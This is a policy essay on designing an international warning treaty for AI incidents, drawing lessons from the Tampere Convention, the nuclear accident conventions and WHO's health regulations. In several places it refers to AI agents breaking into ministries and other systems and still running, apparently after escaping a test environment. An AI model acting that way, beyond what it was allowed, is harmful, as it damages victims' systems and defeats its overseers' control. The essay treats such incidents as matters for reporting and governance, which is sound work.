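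The risk is therefore real, but it depends more on timing and motive than on legal form. An AI treaty negotiated in a year without a major incident would probably attract a membership like Tampere's. After an incident that harmed several countries at once, the leading AI states might join, as they joined the nuclear treaties.

### A coordinator needs people on duty

The Tampere Convention gives the Emergency Relief Coordinator many tasks but no money, and little seems to have come of the inventory or the model agreements.

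The IAEA has far more resources. According to the IAEA's *From Preparedness to Resilience*, its Incident and Emergency Centre operates around the clock and has 29 permanent experts and more than 200 other staff on standby. Under the assistance convention, the agency is also expected to supply resources of its own, including for a first assessment of the accident. After the explosion in Beirut on 4 August 2020, Lebanon asked the agency to find out whether radiation levels had risen. According to the IAEA's *Incident and Emergency Preparedness and Response*, the agency sent a team to help with surveys, samples and analysis. Tampere would only require its coordinator to pass on such a request.

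Perhaps OCHA neglected the lists because nobody used the treaty, rather than the other way round. An office that receives no requests has trouble justifying more staff, and a larger budget would not have made governments send requests. The two nuclear treaties provide no budget for the IAEA's centre, and the agency could build it up because it already had money, scientists and a wider job.

This objection has merit, but it mainly affects the choice of coordinator. The World Food Programme could likewise run the telecommunications cluster because it already had staff and aircraft in disaster areas. Naming an office that does no related work will probably achieve little, even if the treaty adds a modest budget. An AI treaty would do better to use an organisation that already handles computer emergencies at night and at weekends.

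Staffing one desk for all 168 hours of the week takes about five full-time people, allowing for holidays and illness. They would only take messages. Someone would still have to judge whether a report about an agent was credible, and no intergovernmental body has a role for AI comparable to the IAEA's for nuclear accidents.

### A right to ask does not produce a warning

In 1986 governments adopted separate treaties on the same day for warnings and for help in nuclear accidents. They evidently did not expect that giving a state the right to ask for help would also lead it to warn its neighbours. The Tampere Convention includes the right to ask for help but no duty to warn.

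The nuclear notification convention applies when a release of radioactive material has occurred or is likely, and could cross a border and affect safety in another country. The state responsible for the facility must at once tell the countries that may be affected and the IAEA, which informs everyone else. It must then promptly send whatever details it has and update them later. It does not have to wait until it knows the cause. The convention's list of details would need only modest changes for AI, as in this invented example:

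| Details after a nuclear accident | Possible equivalent for an AI incident |
|---|---|
| Time, place and nature of the accident | When the agents got in, to which systems, and what they did |
| Facility or activity involved | The model, and whether it was in training, testing or commercial use |
| Assumed or established cause | For example, a test environment with an open internet connection |
| Nature and quantity of the release | Number and type of files, passwords and settings affected |
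| Protective measures taken or planned | New passwords and blocked accounts |
| Expected behaviour of the release | Whether any agents are still running, and where |

However, a duty to notify does not guarantee notification. In early October 2017, several states told the IAEA that they had detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal, in air samples, according to Nuclear Engineering International. French researchers traced the likely source to the Volga and Ural regions of Russia. Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia* reports that no country or institution claimed responsibility, and that the Russian nuclear complex Mayak denied being the source. In July 2018, the European nuclear regulators' group ENSREG expressed regret that an international commission studying the evidence had reached no joint conclusion.

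Russia is a party to the notification convention. Even if the release came from Russia, the duty to notify may not have applied, because the highest German reading was only 5 thousandths of a becquerel per cubic metre of air. The convention covers releases that could matter for safety in another state, and the state where the accident happened judges this first. A similar threshold for AI would let a developer's government decide that an intrusion abroad was too minor to report.

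The health regulations set stricter deadlines but have had similar problems. WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the city health commission's website. It asked the Chinese authorities for information the next day and received some on 3 January. In September 2019 WHO publicly complained that Tanzania had not shared details of suspected Ebola cases, although Tanzania denied having any. WHO could pursue both cases because the regulations allow it to act on unofficial reports and ask the government concerned to confirm them.

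Some governments send notices that they are not strictly required to send. On 1 January 2024, a magnitude 7.6 earthquake struck Japan. Just over an hour later, a message on the IAEA's reporting system listed six nuclear plants that the earthquake might have affected. All six turned out to be operating normally.

This inference has the firmest support of the five. A treaty meant to produce early notice must contain a duty to notify, but someone must also be able to detect an incident that the responsible state has missed or kept quiet. Air filters detected such incidents in 1986 and 2017. An AI agent leaves traces in computer logs, most of which belong to the developer, the cloud provider or the victim. As in the Medicare case, a reporting deadline doesn't help until somebody has looked at the logs.

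### Laws, contacts and drills

Pakistan had joined Tampere before the 2010 floods, but its customs officers still delayed satellite terminals. The nuclear record contains a similar lapse. According to *Nuclear watchdog slams Japan reaction to Fukushima*, a 2011 AFP report in the Inquirer, IAEA experts found that Japan had never implemented the convention on help in nuclear emergencies. Japan had a large nuclear industry and many capable officials, so neither poverty nor inexperience explains the lapse.

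Between emergencies, the IAEA does much of the work that Tampere left undone. It published its first manual on carrying out the two conventions in January 1989. According to PreventionWeb, officials in a three-day exercise in March 2019 practised notifying the agency of invented accidents, and some then requested help. The exercise takes place every year.

Larger exercises simulate an accident at one plant. In May 2005 countries practised exchanging information about a simulated emergency at Cernavodă in Romania. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Romania hosting nuclear emergency exercise*, Romania, which borders five countries, has since hosted a second exercise.

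All of this developed some time after the treaties took effect. According to a 2006 legal review available from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019), the officials named as contacts under the conventions first met in June 2001, nearly 15 years after the treaties' adoption. The meetings have since become large, with 268 participants from 113 countries at the twelfth, according to the IAEA.

Governments can also check on each other. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers civil nuclear power plants on land, requires each party to report on its own measures and attend a meeting every three years where other parties review the report. The second meeting, in 2002, had about three times as many delegates as the first. Tampere has no regular meeting where a government must explain why its customs rules haven't changed.

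Sceptics can argue that well-run governments prepare without a treaty and that others will neglect one. China, which had not joined the Tampere Convention, let in satellite phones quickly after the Sichuan earthquake. The nuclear conventions are backed by manuals and yearly drills, yet a speaker quoted in Nuclear Engineering International's *Nuclear emergency summit opens in Riyadh* listed better national implementation of them among three continuing challenges.

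Still, the case for preparation is strong, because the governments involved in the failures at the border and at Fukushima had already made the promise. Preparation can spare a willing government from having to find the right official during the emergency, though it cannot make an unwilling one cooperate.

For AI, each country would need a law specifying who can demand a developer's logs, who can order the developer to stop an agent, and who can send the developer's information abroad. An inexpensive drill could test these arrangements. The coordinator would send an invented warning on a Sunday night and time how long it took to reach someone with the power to block the agent's access.

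### Should companies be able to use the channel?

In both of the 2026 incidents, a company knew about the problem before any government did. Tampere lets companies offer help but not request it, so an AI treaty modelled on it would seem to prevent the people with the earliest information from requesting help.

The nuclear system suggests that warnings can travel quickly even when only governments and international organisations exchange them, since the warning from Japan took little more than an hour. The notification convention makes a state responsible for reporting accidents at private facilities under its jurisdiction, which it can do only if it makes operators report to it quickly. A power company therefore doesn't need to contact the International Atomic Energy Agency itself, because its national regulator does so.

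The inference that companies need direct access is therefore too strong. They do not need it if national law requires them to report to a regulator and requires the regulator to pass the report abroad. For AI, the second requirement is missing, since a regulator in California or New York does not have to tell a foreign government. If countries added it, a channel between governments might work well enough.

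Direct access for companies would still help when a government is slow or has reasons to keep quiet. But someone could impersonate a developer and report a false attack, or a company could accuse a rival. The coordinator could reduce these risks by treating a company's message as WHO treats a news report, and asking the government concerned to confirm it. In the meantime, the coordinator could send the affected country a warning labelled as unconfirmed. This would be a smaller step than giving companies the same rights as states.

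### How far the comparison holds

Governments might use an AI treaty more often than they use Tampere. Telecommunications equipment can reach a disaster area without the convention, as it did in Tonga, but a hospital whose computers are under attack cannot get the AI developer's logs from a charity. Twenty years without a documented request under Tampere would therefore be a poor guide to demand for an AI treaty.

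In other respects, an AI treaty would face harder problems. A satellite terminal contains few secrets that matter to the country lending it, but a full account of an AI incident could reveal what a model can do, how its developer tests it, or which security flaw the agents used. Someone could then exploit that flaw elsewhere before it is fixed.

The nuclear treaties offer partial answers. A government can mark details it sends under the notification convention as confidential, and under the assistance convention both sides may use confidential information only for the agreed help. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's legal review, the five recognised nuclear weapon states implicitly included their military facilities when they accepted a duty to report all accidents. That is a notable concession from rivals, though they can report a radioactive release without explaining how the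 reactor works.

**Liability** could also discourage notices. A company that admits its AI agents broke into a ministry may be helping that ministry sue it. The nuclear notification convention does not address this, and the nuclear assistance convention protects only those who come to help. An AI treaty could state that a notice is not an admission of fault, but it could hardly promise immunity for the incident itself, because the victims' governments would object.

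Rivalry might be the greatest obstacle, because an intrusion by AI agents, unlike an earthquake, can look like an attack. Officials in the developer's country might also worry that a quick notice would reveal how closely they monitored the company.

Neither Tampere nor the nuclear treaties can show how governments would behave in that position. The five inferences hold best for cases like Country E's, where nobody suspects an attack and both governments want the networks working again. For incidents between rivals, the evidence on contacts and drills is still useful, but the evidence on membership and willingness to report is much weaker.

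### Hotline, added duty or voluntary arrangement

A government that wants better warnings could start without a new treaty by setting up a direct line with one other country, trying to add AI to an existing agreement, or joining a voluntary arrangement.

| | Who takes part | How quickly it could start | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral hotline | Two governments | Within months | Either may stay silent or refuse to answer |
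| Duty added to an existing treaty | Usually only states that accept the addition | Probably years | The leading AI states may decline |
| Voluntary contacts and standard messages | Any willing state or company | Within months | Nobody has to send a warning |
| New treaty | States that join | One month to several years in the cases above | Membership and enforcement |

The **hotline** is best suited to the danger that one power mistakes an accident for an attack. Washington and Moscow agreed on theirs in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and it was working by the end of August. But either side can refuse to talk. In February 2023, according to the Pentagon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The new US-China channel for AI incidents could fail in the same way.

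**Adding a duty** to an existing treaty is slower than it sounds. Amending Tampere would require another protocol that thirty states had to join, and the United States and China would still not be parties. Both are parties to the nuclear notification convention, and once a two-thirds majority adopts a protocol to it, only three states need to join for the protocol to take effect. But the protocol would bind only the states that joined it, and the IAEA's expertise is in radiation.

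The health regulations avoid some of this delay because a revision binds each WHO member unless the member objects in time. Amendments adopted in June 2024 took effect in September 2025, though the United States rejected them. Adding an AI duty to these regulations would make sense only for incidents that threatened public health, such as an AI agent disabling hospitals. The American withdrawal from WHO, which took effect in January 2026, also makes the regulations less effective for reaching the main AI developers.

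A voluntary arrangement can be useful in emergencies, and much of the nuclear system works this way. States register experts and equipment with the IAEA for use abroad, but registration does not automatically oblige them to help. The agency also encourages reports of events below the treaty's threshold. Its reporting system has users in 173 member states, 41 more than the number of states that have joined the notification convention. The Red Cross guidelines on disaster relief, which are not binding, have prompted more documented changes in national law than Tampere has.

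The best first step is therefore probably a voluntary list of contacts who answer at any hour, with a standard message and a yearly drill. The UN's directory of contacts for cyber incidents could supply part of the list. Governments would also need to require their own developers to report incidents abroad and their regulators to forward the reports, and can do so without waiting for others to sign. The United States and China also need their direct line, because neither is likely to send its most sensitive warnings through a list open to everyone.

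These steps would leave one gap, because a government could still learn of an incident from its own developer and decide not to tell the affected country. Closing that gap would take a binding duty to notify, like the one in the nuclear notification convention but with a lower threshold and a deadline in hours. Negotiators could start with a short text that covers only the warning and leaves out Tampere's detailed rules on equipment and payment.
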